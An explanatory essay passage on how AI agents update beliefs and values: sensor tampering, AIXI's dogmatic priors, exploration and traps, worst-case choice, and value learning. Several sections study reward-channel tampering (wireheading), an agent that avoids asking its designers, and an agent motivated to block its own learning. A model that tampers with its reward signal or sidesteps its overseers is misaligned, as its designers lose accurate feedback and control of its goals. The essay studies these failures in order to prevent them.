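This spares the agent from listing every possible experience in advance, which seems useful for people. But estimates made after the event are easier to bias towards a favoured conclusion, and Konek requires only that they be consistent and fit the agent's beliefs about objective chances. A designer who can write down the likelihoods beforehand should probably do so.

### Thirty signals in a row

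The difference between the approaches grows when the channel keeps sending the same signal. Suppose the robot receives thirty 1s while the room and the channel stay the same, and the signals are independent given the state of both. An intact channel in a clean room would produce this run with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042. Multiplying by the prior of 0.475 gives 0.020. Each of the two tampered rows keeps its prior of 0.025, and the row for a dirty room with an intact channel is negligible.

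After dividing by the total of about 0.070, the probability of tampering is 0.71 and the probability that the room is clean is 0.64. The robot is now less confident that the room is clean than it was after one signal.

A robot that updates only on "clean" and "dirty" does much worse, whether it uses Jeffrey's rule to set the probability of "clean" to 0.86 each time or treats every signal as virtual evidence as strong as the first, about 6.2:1.

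| Method | Clean after one 1 | Clean after thirty 1s | Tampering after thirty 1s | Clean after then learning of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule on "clean" and "dirty" | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Virtual evidence on "clean" and "dirty" | 0.86 | Almost 1 | 0.05 | Almost 1 |
| Sensor model | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The robot can also use the sensor model to work out when to check the channel. Suppose, as in the last section, that cleaning costs 30 cents and leaving a dirty room costs $1. After one signal, learning for certain whether the channel is intact would save the robot about 2 cents on average. After thirty signals, it would save nearly 9 cents, because the robot would be almost certain the room was clean if the channel was intact, and would return to a probability of 0.5 if it had been tampered with. An inspection would save the other two robots nothing, since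 neither result would change their probability that the room is clean.

A later 0 can make the robot almost certain that the room is clean. By itself, a 0 from an intact channel favours a dirty room by 9:1, but after the thirty 1s it also rules out tampering, which means that the 1s were genuine readings. If a tampered channel sends a 0 one time in a hundred, the probability that the room is clean still rises, but only from about 0.68 to 0.92.

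More signals of 1 would make the robot nearly certain of tampering and bring its probability that the room is clean back towards 0.5, as in the earlier run of fifty 1s. The calculation relies on the designers describing tampering correctly. If tampering could produce a realistic mixture of 1s and 0s, the robot might never detect it.

### Which fact does the agent become certain of?

Conditionalizing on the wrong description of the evidence can cause errors even if the description is true. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, uses coins to show this. Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and an observer learns that at least one landed heads. The probability that both did depends on how the observer learned it:

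- If a reliable sign announces that it is not the case that neither landed heads, the probability is 1/3.
- If the observer sees one coin land heads but can't tell whose it is, the probability is 1/2.
- If the observer sees a coin showing heads twice, and thinks it equally likely that these were the same coin or different ones, the probability is 3/4.

Conditionalizing on "at least one landed heads" always gives 1/3. Yablo attributes this to the rigidity of conditionalization, which multiplies the probability of every way the proposition could be true by the same factor, even if the observer has learned something about which way is actual.

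He proposes a rule called active conditioning. The observer assigns new probabilities to the facts she may have learned, then uses them to average her old probabilities conditional on each fact. If she sees heads on one coin but can't tell whose it is, she thinks it equally likely to be Al's or Betty's. Either way, the unseen coin has a 1/2 probability of being heads, so the average is 1/2.

An engineer can get the same answer, 1/2, by having the observer conditionalize on the right event, "I saw the coin on the left land heads". Yablo considers this reply and doesn't think it is definitely wrong, but he objects that real experiences would need extremely complicated descriptions, and that people can't be expected to have prior probabilities for them. Jeffrey avoided such descriptions for a similar reason. He thought the best one could do with a glimpse of cloth was to report how it affected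 the observer's beliefs.

That objection applies less to a machine, because a program can store the exact bits it received, and with Schwarz's tags it doesn't have to describe them. The program still needs suitable likelihoods for the bits, which may be very hard to obtain.

Yablo doesn't discuss undermining, and his rule doesn't settle the problem. The rule isn't rigid with respect to the proposition learned, but it preserves the old probabilities conditional on each alternative the learning event might have presented. Konek proves that a fact irrelevant to those alternatives before the update is still irrelevant afterwards. But the rule lets the agent be unsure what it was shown, which isn't possible for an agent that is certain of the signal at its boundary.

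### Faults inside the boundary

Jeffrey objected to any division between an outer world that people can be wrong about and an inner experience that they can't be wrong about. The optic nerve is noisy, and later stages of processing in the brain receive only what earlier stages pass on. The signal seems never to reach a point where it becomes completely reliable and stays that way.

David Lewis accepted part of this. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, he describes conditionalization as advice for an idealised subject who runs no risk of mistaking the evidence and can only lose by hedging against such mistakes, and Jeffrey's advice as meant for fallible subjects. Schwarz writes on his blog that the standard picture requires a kind of sensitivity, in which the agent is certain to update on E if E is true and certain not to if E is false.

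The possible inputs should also exclude one another. Huttegger discusses an unmarked clock that a person can read only to within a minute, so the evidence at one time overlaps with the evidence a minute later. Gallow's example of the green sphere showed that conditionalizing on overlapping evidence can lead to a sure loss. A digital register is less prone to this overlap because it is designed to hold exactly one string at a time.

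But a register can fail, and even a small chance of error can matter a great deal. In one of Konek's examples, a woman with a 0.1% prior probability of having HIV takes a test that is correct 95% of the time and reads the result as positive. If she couldn't have misread it, her probability of having HIV rises to about 1.9%. If she thinks that anxiety would make her misread one negative result in a hundred, the probability that the test was positive is only 84%, because negative results are much more common than positive ones. Her probability of having HIV is then about 1.6%.

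The engineering solution is to move the boundary of certainty inwards, from the channel to memory. If the wire between them may be faulty, the robot should conditionalize on "memory holds a 1" and include the wire in its sensor model. Suppose the wire flips one signal in a hundred, and an engineer reports that it flipped this one. The probability of such a report is 0.95 if the wire did flip the signal and 0.001 if it did not. The robot's probability that the channel sent a 1 drops to about 0.10, and its probability that the room is clean drops to about 0.18. Jeffrey's rule allowed the same revision earlier, but here the robot has worked out the new probabilities itself.

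The robot has still conditionalized on "memory holds a 1", and something may alter the memory overnight. Timothy Williamson and Sarah Moss, whose view Huttegger discusses, hold that an agent's probabilities at any time come from conditionalizing an underlying prior on the evidence it has at that time, so it doesn't have to start from yesterday's beliefs. To handle the overnight risk, the robot could keep its original prior and recalculate its probabilities each morning from whatever its memory now holds, allowing for the possibility that someone has changed the record. For the traveller to Shangri-La, this method gives the mountain road a probability of 0.5 on arrival.

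In return, the agent gives up much of its coherence over time. Huttegger shows that the same prior can lead to certainty in a proposition today and certainty in its negation tomorrow. A weak connection between the days remains if each day's possible beliefs average to the same prior. In that case, no bet is sure to seem favourable to the agent on the first day and unfavourable on the second. The method also assumes that the prior is intact, but an intruder who can rewrite the robot's records may be able to rewrite its prior too.

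Hardware faults can also corrupt the calculation. Engineers often handle these below the level of the agent's reasoning, for example by running each calculation on three processors and taking the majority answer. If each processor errs one time in a thousand, and the errors are independent, the majority errs only about three times in a million. This is a strong argument for leaving ordinary faults out of the robot's beliefs, but a weaker one for leaving out deliberate tampering, which could affect all three processors at once.

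An agent could instead attach a degree of confidence to each calculation and repeat the ones that matter most. This fits Jeffrey's approach well, though an engineer could also build a sensor model for the processors. Either way, some part of the machine has to carry out the update, and the agent can't doubt the whole process while using it.

The boundary is hardest to defend for mathematics. A long calculation, such as the earlier test for a prime number, can give an agent good reason to change its beliefs even though the result comes from inside the agent. If the agent's own reasoning can supply evidence, there is less reason to reserve a special class of propositions for outside signals. A teacher might also want to give the agent uncertain evidence about an abstract question directly, without a sensor model of the teacher.

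Still, giving up certainty about inputs doesn't remove the boundary where the agent begins to treat messages as evidence, though the designer can choose where to put it. A camera produces likelihood ratios only if someone builds it to do so, and the program has to accept those ratios in some definite form.

### The cost of modelling the sensor

A complete sensor model can be very large. Each new yes-or-no condition that might affect the signal doubles the number of rows, so twenty conditions and two states of the room give more than two million rows. Schwarz says that a robot that conditionalized exactly on its signals would quickly become impossible to run. He lists several shortcuts, such as estimating probabilities from random samples, or using a Bayesian network to avoid storing combinations of variables that don't affect each other.

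Another shortcut is to divide the work between two stages. A sensory module uses a simple sensor model to find the most likely interpretation of the raw signal, then passes only that interpretation to the central system. Schwarz suggests that human perception may work like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, one of two equal lines looks longer even to someone who knows they are equal, so a person can disbelieve the interpretation that the visual system supplies.

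For the robot, the module's output would be another signal to doubt. The central system could conditionalize on "the module reported a clean room" and use a much smaller model of how often the module is wrong. But it would lose any information the module discarded, including details that might have revealed tampering.

Designers therefore must choose which faults to model. Random errors that average out may not need separate rows, and redundant hardware can handle many others. Leaving out a fault that affects every signal the same way is much more dangerous, because each repeated signal makes the agent more confident of the same mistake.

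## Why is a prior without zeros not enough for an agent that acts?

Suppose the designers have modelled every fault they could think of, every hypothesis in the agent's prior has a positive weight, and each hypothesis gives a positive probability to every finite run of signals. If the agent only predicts, and one of its hypotheses is true, it will eventually predict about as well as if it had known the truth from the start. An agent that also chooses actions can have the same prior, predict perfectly, and still never discover that a much better action was available.

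### What a positive weight buys a predictor

One way to score a predictor is by log loss. At each step, it pays the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the percept that arrived, so a confident mistake is expensive. Let Q be a mixture of hypotheses in which the true one, P, has weight w. The other hypotheses can only add to the probability that Q gives a sequence x, so

Q(x) ≥ w × P(x)

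and therefore

ln P(x) − ln Q(x) ≤ ln(1/w)

The left side is the predictor's total excess loss compared with a predictor that knew the truth from the start. It never exceeds ln(1/w), however long the sequence gets. If someone has tampered with the robot's reward channel and the robot gave this a prior of 0.05, its total excess loss is at most about 3. With a prior of one in a million, the limit is about 13.8.

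In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) uses the same inequality to limit the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the true hypothesis is deterministic and the predictor always guesses the percept it considers most likely. When it guesses wrong, it has given the actual percept a probability of at most 1/2, so the weight of the true hypothesis at least doubles. That weight can't exceed one, so the predictor can make at most four mistakes if the weight started at 0.05, and at most nineteen if it started at one in a million.

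David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result in 1962, known as merging of opinions. Suppose the learner gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under the truth, as it does whenever it puts positive weight on the true hypothesis. Then, with probability one, the largest gap between the learner's probability and the true probability for any event shrinks to zero as data arrive. This includes events that no finite amount of data could settle, such as every raven being black.

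An agent that gives every finite run of signals a positive probability can still fail to learn. Leike gives an example with two coins, where the first lands heads with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. Someone who is certain she has the first coin gives every run of n tosses a probability of at least 1/3ⁿ. If she has the second, she never learns this, because she has no other hypothesis. In the long run, heads will make up at most half of the tosses, but she gives that outcome probability zero.

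### When the truth is outside the class

Now suppose she gives each of the two coins a probability of 0.5, and the coin on the table is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 coin, and each tail halves them. As with the earlier channel that sent equal numbers of 0s and 1s, her odds keep returning to even, but most of the time they are far from even. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 93% chance that she is more than 99.9% sure of one of the two hypotheses, although both are false.

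Her predictions are also worse than those of someone who knows that the coin is fair. Under either hypothesis, her loss is higher by an average of ½ ln(9/8), or about 0.059, per toss. Over 10,000 tosses, the total excess will almost always be more than 500.

Demski and Garrabrant explain that part of the guarantee still holds in such cases. If each hypothesis is an expert and its weight is the agent's initial trust in that expert, then the agent's total loss exceeds that of an expert with weight w by at most ln(1/w), whether or not any expert is right. So the observer of the coin loses at most ln 2, about 0.69, more than the better of her two experts, but both predict poorly. Demski and Garrabrant add that without a true hypothesis, an agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of averages and hidden variables may be bad.

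These errors lose her money when she acts on her beliefs. When she is nearly sure of the 2/3 coin, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and lose 10 cents on average. After a long enough run of tails, she will overpay for tickets on tails.

Adding a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair, would solve her problem. Even if she gave it a weight of one in a million, her total excess loss could not exceed 13.8. This suggests that designers, at least of predictors, should worry more about leaving hypotheses out than about getting the weights exactly right.

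### AIXI and the choice of language

AIXI, with its enormous class of environments, takes this advice as far as it can go. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write its mixture as

ξ(e_<t ‖ a_<t) = Σ w_ν ν(e_<t ‖ a_<t)

Here ν(e_<t ‖ a_<t) is the probability that environment ν produces the percepts received before step t if the agent takes the actions a_<t, and w_ν is the weight of ν.

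A common choice of weight for an environment ν is 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν. This length depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice matters little for prediction, because switching languages changes the limit on the number of errors only by a constant.

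Leike and Hutter show that this protection doesn't extend to AIXI's behaviour. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. The bound on log loss covers only the percepts the agent receives, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will correct a mistaken belief about an action it never tries.

In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, AIXI has two possible actions and counts only the rewards from its first m steps. Every program in the language starts with m arbitrary bits, one for each step, which determine whether AIXI's action is swapped for the other one before the environment responds. Since AIXI gives all combinations of bits equal weight, it expects the same percepts whatever it does. Every policy is therefore optimal, even though no environment has zero weight. Leike and Hutter admit that this language is unnatural.

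### The dogmatic prior

Their second construction makes AIXI obey any chosen policy π, provided that a computer program could carry it out. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν starts giving it a reward of 0 and continues forever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. They then build a new mixture from ν and ξ, where ε is a small positive number:

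ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Because ξ′ includes ξ, it still gives every environment a positive weight. But if the agent has followed π so far, and the expected value of continuing under ξ is above ε, then following π is its only optimal choice. (Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Leike and Hutter scale expected values to the same range.)

The proof compares continuing with π to deviating from it. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so no percept changes their relative weights. After rescaling, ν always has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has ε/(1 + ε). If the agent continues with π, its expected value is the same under both and is above ε by assumption. If it deviates, it gets 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it expects at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

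If ε is small enough, AIXI's expected total reward is as close as we like to that of π in every environment. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, every policy, including doing nothing, has a prior of this kind under which it is the only optimal policy, at least along the histories it produces. So we learn little about an agent's behaviour from knowing that it is optimal for a prior without zeros.

A small case shows how the agent gets stuck. Suppose the cleaning robot earns an average of 0.5 per step in the kitchen and has never opened the door to the hall. It considers two hypotheses, which agree about the kitchen:

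- With weight 0.01, opening the door leads to a reward of 1 at every step from then on.
- With weight 0.99, opening the door leads to a reward of 0 at every step from then on.

Opening the door has an expected reward of 0.01 per step, so the robot stays in the kitchen. Each percept there is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the weights will still be 0.01 and 0.99 after a million steps. The robot's excess log loss is zero, because it predicts the kitchen perfectly. If the hall would in fact give a reward of 1, the robot misses out on 0.5 per step forever and never finds out. It would open the door only if the kitchen's average reward fell below 0.01.

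The robot stays put because it believes that the harm would be permanent. Suppose instead that, under the bad hypothesis, the hall gave a reward of 0 only while the robot was there, and the robot could return to the kitchen after one step. With N steps left, looking once would then be worth 0.01N + 0.99 × 0.5(N − 1) on average, compared with 0.5N for staying. A robot with more than 99 steps left would therefore open the door, even though it believes the hall probably gives no reward.

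The robot would not benefit from doubting its percepts. It could use Jeffrey's rule or a detailed sensor model for everything it sees in the kitchen, but nothing there is evidence about the hall. A wiring diagram on the kitchen wall would help if the two hypotheses predicted different diagrams. Leike and Hutter's construction excludes such evidence, because ν matches ξ until the agent disobeys.

### Exploration and irreversible mistakes

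An obvious remedy is to make the agent sometimes try actions that look bad under its prior. Leike and Hutter suggest adding an exploration component to AIXI. They also mention optimism, or acting as if the more favourable hypotheses were true.

Leike studies Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to the hypothesis's current weight, acts for a while as though it were certain of it, and then picks again. Leike proves that in any environment in the class, the value of this agent's policy converges to the value of the optimal policy.

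In the small case, the robot picks the favourable hypothesis about once in every hundred draws, so it has a 63% chance of opening the door within the first hundred. If the hall gives a reward of 1, the robot's reward doubles from then on. If the door leads to permanent zeros, the robot loses all future reward. The theorem still holds in that case because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current situation, where every policy now gets zero reward.

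Leike has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes in order to limit its total losses. Its regret, the shortfall compared with the optimal policy, then grows more slowly than the number of steps. This assumption is reasonable for a video game that restarts after each failure, but much less so for a robot that can damage its own reward channel. Leike notes that exploring may lead an agent into traps, and that it generally isn't clear how much exploration is worth the risk.

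The robot may not have to take the risk itself. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, has proposed a baseline for a setting in which the agent can hand any step to a human. Someone who knows the wiring could open the door or leave it shut, and the robot could learn from that choice. This works only if the human knows more about the danger than the robot does.

### Whose uncertainty does the prior express?

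The robot in the kitchen is behaving perfectly by the standard of its own prior. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to using that standard. They argue that a prior designers choose and install in an agent is just a component of the algorithm, and so part of what should be evaluated. They recommend judging the agent by the designers' own uncertainty, or by a third party's.

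Suppose the designers think there is a 90% chance that the hall gives a reward of 1. By their estimate, opening the door is worth 0.9 per step, and the robot's caution loses them 0.4 per step. If they instead put the chance at 20%, they would agree with the robot's decision, even though they would still think the robot was much too pessimistic.

Marklund and colleagues attribute the designers' uncertainty to two sources: they may lack facts about the environment, and they may have had too little time to write down what they already know, including their own preferences. An agent's prior can therefore be wrong about matters its designers could have settled with more time.

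The standard of comparison matters as well as the prior. Measured by regret, the robot's two possible mistakes are equally bad. It loses 0.5 per step if it stays in the kitchen when the hall gives a reward of 1, and the same amount if it opens the door when the door leads to zeros. Marklund and colleagues instead compare the agent's performance with two other values. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, and it is usually far worse. They measure a catastrophe by how far performance falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. A robot that never leaves the kitchen may still do better than the baseline. One that breaks a vase falls slightly below it, and one that undoes years of human work falls much further.

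### Agents that belong to the world they predict

The predictor's guarantees hold only if its prior gives the true environment positive weight, and an agent that is part of its environment may be unable to assign that weight. AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment in its class. A full description of the world would include those choices, so it would generally lie outside the class.

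Standard AIXI avoids the problem by predicting only percepts and taking its actions as given. In their work on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter examine a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts actions and percepts as a single sequence, as if the same laws produced both. They test it in about the simplest environment possible, where each percept copies the action before it. For some action sequences, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts falls to zero, while the standard mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive number.

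Joint AIXI weights its hypotheses by how well they predict its own actions as well as its percepts. A hypothesis that predicted the actions well gains weight, even if it is worse at predicting percepts. So a simple, correct rule for the percepts can fail to outweigh other hypotheses if the actions are complicated enough.

Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial repair. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than one. If the agent rescales these probabilities at each step to sum to one, it learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds for environments with chance in them. It is also unclear how much the original failure matters, because the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself.

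*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a more ambitious approach, in which each hypothesis covers a whole universe, including the agent. The agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe has a positive weight, a condition known as a grain of truth. Constructing a class of hypotheses that meets this condition is difficult. If two agents each predict the other by simulating it, neither will ever finish. To avoid this, the framework uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. When any definite answer would create a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents built this way still need unlimited computing power.

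Agents that predict themselves can treat their own choices as evidence. If two copies of a program play a game in which each can cooperate with or betray the other, a copy that decides to cooperate can infer that the other will probably do the same.

Zeros also become a problem again when an agent predicts its own actions. Demski and Garrabrant note that if an agent is certain it won't take an action, computing the action's expected value by conditioning means dividing zero by zero. The agent therefore needs to give every available action a positive probability. Even then, like the robot at the door, it may wrongly expect an action to turn out badly, avoid it, and never get the feedback that would correct the mistake. The main convergence result in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* doesn't rule this out, since it guarantees only that each agent's policy will be nearly the best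 one according to that agent's own beliefs.

### Credal sets and the worst case

If designers can't list the true hypothesis, or can't defend any particular weights, they can give the agent a credal set, which contains several probability distributions without assigning weights to them. Researchers often call this kind of uncertainty Knightian. A common decision rule is to calculate each action's expected value under every distribution and pick the action whose lowest expected value is highest.

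AIXI may already be doing something like worst-case choice. When a program in its mixture may stop, the probabilities it gives to what comes next add up to less than 1, and the usual interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest treating it as complete ignorance about what comes next. Each such program then corresponds to a credal set, which contains every distribution that gives each event at least the probability the program guarantees. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death, so worst-case choice agrees with standard AIXI.

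The two interpretations can differ if the lowest reward is above 0. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the agent gets it. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. If ending means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If ending means ignorance, and every possible continuation gives at least 1 per step, always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice. So a worst-case agent's caution depends on which outcomes it considers. Wyeth and Hutter also say that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

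Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which combines credal sets with a new update rule. Each element of the agent's belief is a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, which together give a payoff f the value λE_μ[f] + b, where E_μ is the expected value under μ. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds to b the value those histories would have contributed. Without this addition, the agent could abandon a sound plan halfway through, because the worst distribution for the rest of the plan may not be the worst one for the whole plan.

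*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a small agent of this kind on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms. In one test, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents it is compared with do worse in the worst case, but each started out certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

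A second test resembles the door to the hall. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better, but not to whether the world is risky. The two Bayesian agents have a prior for both. The greedy one always picks the arm with the highest expected reward, and the other uses Thompson sampling.

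| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
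| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one that is nearly certain the world is safe. Thompson sampling barely helps the agent that is nearly certain of safety, and it almost doubles the catastrophe rate of the agent with the right prior.

When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gives it high regret. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If so, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 means that it chose the poorer arm 99 times out of 100. Even if the greedy Bayesian had the maximum regret of 960 in every risky world, its average regret would be only about 10.

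On the same figures, a greedy Bayesian that knew which arm was better would avoid that arm if its prior probability for a risky world was above 4%. So the test shows the harm done by a very overconfident prior, and a moderate prior would have prevented most of that harm. The infra-Bayesian agent has the advantage that nobody had to choose this probability. Aryal and colleagues describe their program as a proof of concept. It handles only problems with a few outcomes and no changing state, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

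A worst-case robot would leave the door to the hall shut for the same reason as the dogmatic one, since the lowest possible reward in the hall is 0 and the kitchen gives a reward of 0.5. It would stay in the kitchen even if its designers were 99% sure that the hall was safe, because its rule doesn't take probabilities into account. To get the robot through the door, they would have to remove the bad hypothesis from the set, and the robot would then have no protection if that hypothesis were true.

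## How can a reward signal serve as evidence of what is valuable?

The robots in the last section had different beliefs about what lay behind the door, but they all aimed to collect reward. Better beliefs would not change that aim. A robot with a perfect sensor model knows that a short-circuited reward channel sends a 1 whatever the state of the room. If it aims to receive 1s, it has a good reason to short-circuit the channel, a behavior researchers call wireheading.

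Designers could instead have the agent treat the reward signal as evidence of what they want. The agent then treats their wishes as one more unknown fact about the world and learns about them from rewards, much as it might learn the temperature from a thermometer.

### Two objectives

Let s be the state that follows an action a, including the condition of both the room and the sensor, and let r be the signal. An agent that maximises the expected signal picks the action with the highest

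V_signal(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) r

A value learner has a set of candidate utility functions. Each one, u, gives every state a number u(s) for how good it is. The agent has a posterior probability P(u), based on its evidence so far, that u is what the designers want. It picks the action with the highest

V_value(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(u) u(s)

To compare the two in the clean-room example, suppose that the room starts dirty, that cleaning always works, and that only the robot can tamper with the channel. An intact channel reports the room's value without error. With probability 0.8, the designers want the room clean, so a clean room has value 1 and a dirty room has value 0. With probability 0.2, they want the robot to leave the room alone, perhaps because someone has laid out papers on the floor, and the values are reversed.

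| Action | Expected signal | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short-circuit the sensor | 1 | 0.2 |

The signal maximiser short-circuits the sensor. The value learner cleans the room instead, because short-circuiting the sensor would leave the room unchanged and so be worth no more to the learner than doing nothing.

### Judging the future by what the agent will know

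The value learner's formula uses the robot's present probabilities, but the robot may learn more before it finishes acting. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that allows for this. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains the rule, the agent considers every possible history h of actions and observations, and weights each utility function by the probability it would have after that history:

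V(a) = Σ P(h | a) P(u | h) u(h)

Suppose the robot can ask the designers what they want and then do it. Under Dewey's rule, asking is worth 1, since the robot will do the right thing whatever the answer. Cleaning without asking is worth 0.8. But if the robot judged the action that follows each answer by its present probabilities, asking would be worth only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, because one time in five it would leave the room alone, which it now considers probably wrong. It would therefore clean without asking.

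*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this mistake with an agent that is evenly split on whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Judging by its present values, it expects a utility of 1 if it first asks which it should do and 1.5 if it kills without asking, so it doesn't ask.

Dewey's rule still needs a likelihood that connects signals to values. Suppose the designers program the robot to assume that the signal always equals the value of the current state. If the robot short-circuits the sensor in a dirty room, it will receive a signal of 1. Only the hypothesis that the designers want the room left alone makes a dirty room worth 1, so the probability of that hypothesis will rise from 0.2 to 1. The robot can predict this, so it values short-circuiting at 1 and cleaning at 0.8, just as the signal maximiser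 does.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a value learner has the same objective as an ordinary reinforcement learner if its likelihood rules out, after a signal r, every utility function that does not give the current state the value r. The remaining utility functions all agree on the state's value, so its expected value equals the signal.

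Hibbard avoided the problem in *Model-based Utility Functions* by having the agent infer a model of its environment and calculate utility from the model. Everitt and Hutter agree that such an agent would not wirehead, but someone has to write its utility function. That is hard for a goal such as making people happy, and harder if the agent's model is a neural network that its designers can't interpret.

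### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep learning from rewards, so they restricted the agent's actions instead. Their agent has two belief distributions:

- B describes what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of receiving the signal r there, including the effects of any tampering.
- C describes values. C(u) is the prior probability of a utility function u, and C(r | s) is the total probability of the utility functions that give state s the value r.

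B therefore predicts the observed reward, while C predicts the true reward. The two predictions should match if the channel is honest. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every signal r and every state s that the action might lead to. Everitt and Hutter call such actions consistency preserving.

| State after the action | Probability of a 1 under B | Probability of a 1 under C | Allowed? |
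|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, sensor intact | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Dirty, sensor intact | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Clean, sensor short-circuited | 1 | 0.8 | No |
| Dirty, sensor short-circuited | 1 | 0.2 | No |

Their main theorem shows what this achieves. The agent ranks the allowed actions by

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

By Bayes' theorem, C(u | s, r) is C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s). The constraint makes B(r | s) equal to the denominator, so the two cancel. For each u, the remaining probabilities C(r | s, u) add up to one over all signals, which leaves

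V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The reward signal no longer appears in the agent's objective, so the agent gains nothing by controlling it. The agent can still learn from the signal. If the robot cleans the room and receives a 1, its probability that the designers want a clean room rises from 0.8 to 1. But before it acts, its beliefs about values must meet the expectation condition from the betting arguments, so it can't expect them to shift in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter adapted this requirement from Armstrong, who called it "conservation of expected ethics".

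An agent programmed directly with the last formula would never learn anything about values if C were fixed. If the agent updated C after each step, its goals would change slightly each time, giving it a reason to stop itself from learning.

### What the constraint requires

The designers don't have to list the ways the agent could tamper with its sensor, or detect tampering from the agent's internal state. But they need a C that matches B wherever the channel is intact. Everitt and Hutter suggest working backwards to C from a few states where the designers know the channel is intact, and in the example one is enough. If an intact channel in a clean room sends a 1 with probability 0.8, then C must assign probability 0.8 to the designers wanting a clean room.

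They tried this in a small simulation with 20 states, each of which combined one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor. The sensor could be honest, reverse the sign of the reward, always report the minimum of −3, or always report the maximum of 3. The agent had ten candidate utility functions and could move straight to any state. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state whose sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent recovered C accurately from two honest states, and under most settings the constraint let it choose only states with an honest sensor.

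This confirms the algebra, but it is a weak test of whether designers could meet the requirements. Everitt and Hutter built B from a prior over the same ten utility functions, which guaranteed that a matching C existed.

The constraint can forbid too much when even an intact channel makes errors. Suppose, as in the original example, that it errs one time in ten. The probability of a 1 after cleaning is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 under B but still 0.8 under C, so the constraint forbids the robot from cleaning the room. The designers could fix this by including the error rate in C's likelihood, and the proof would still work, but they would need to know the error rate.

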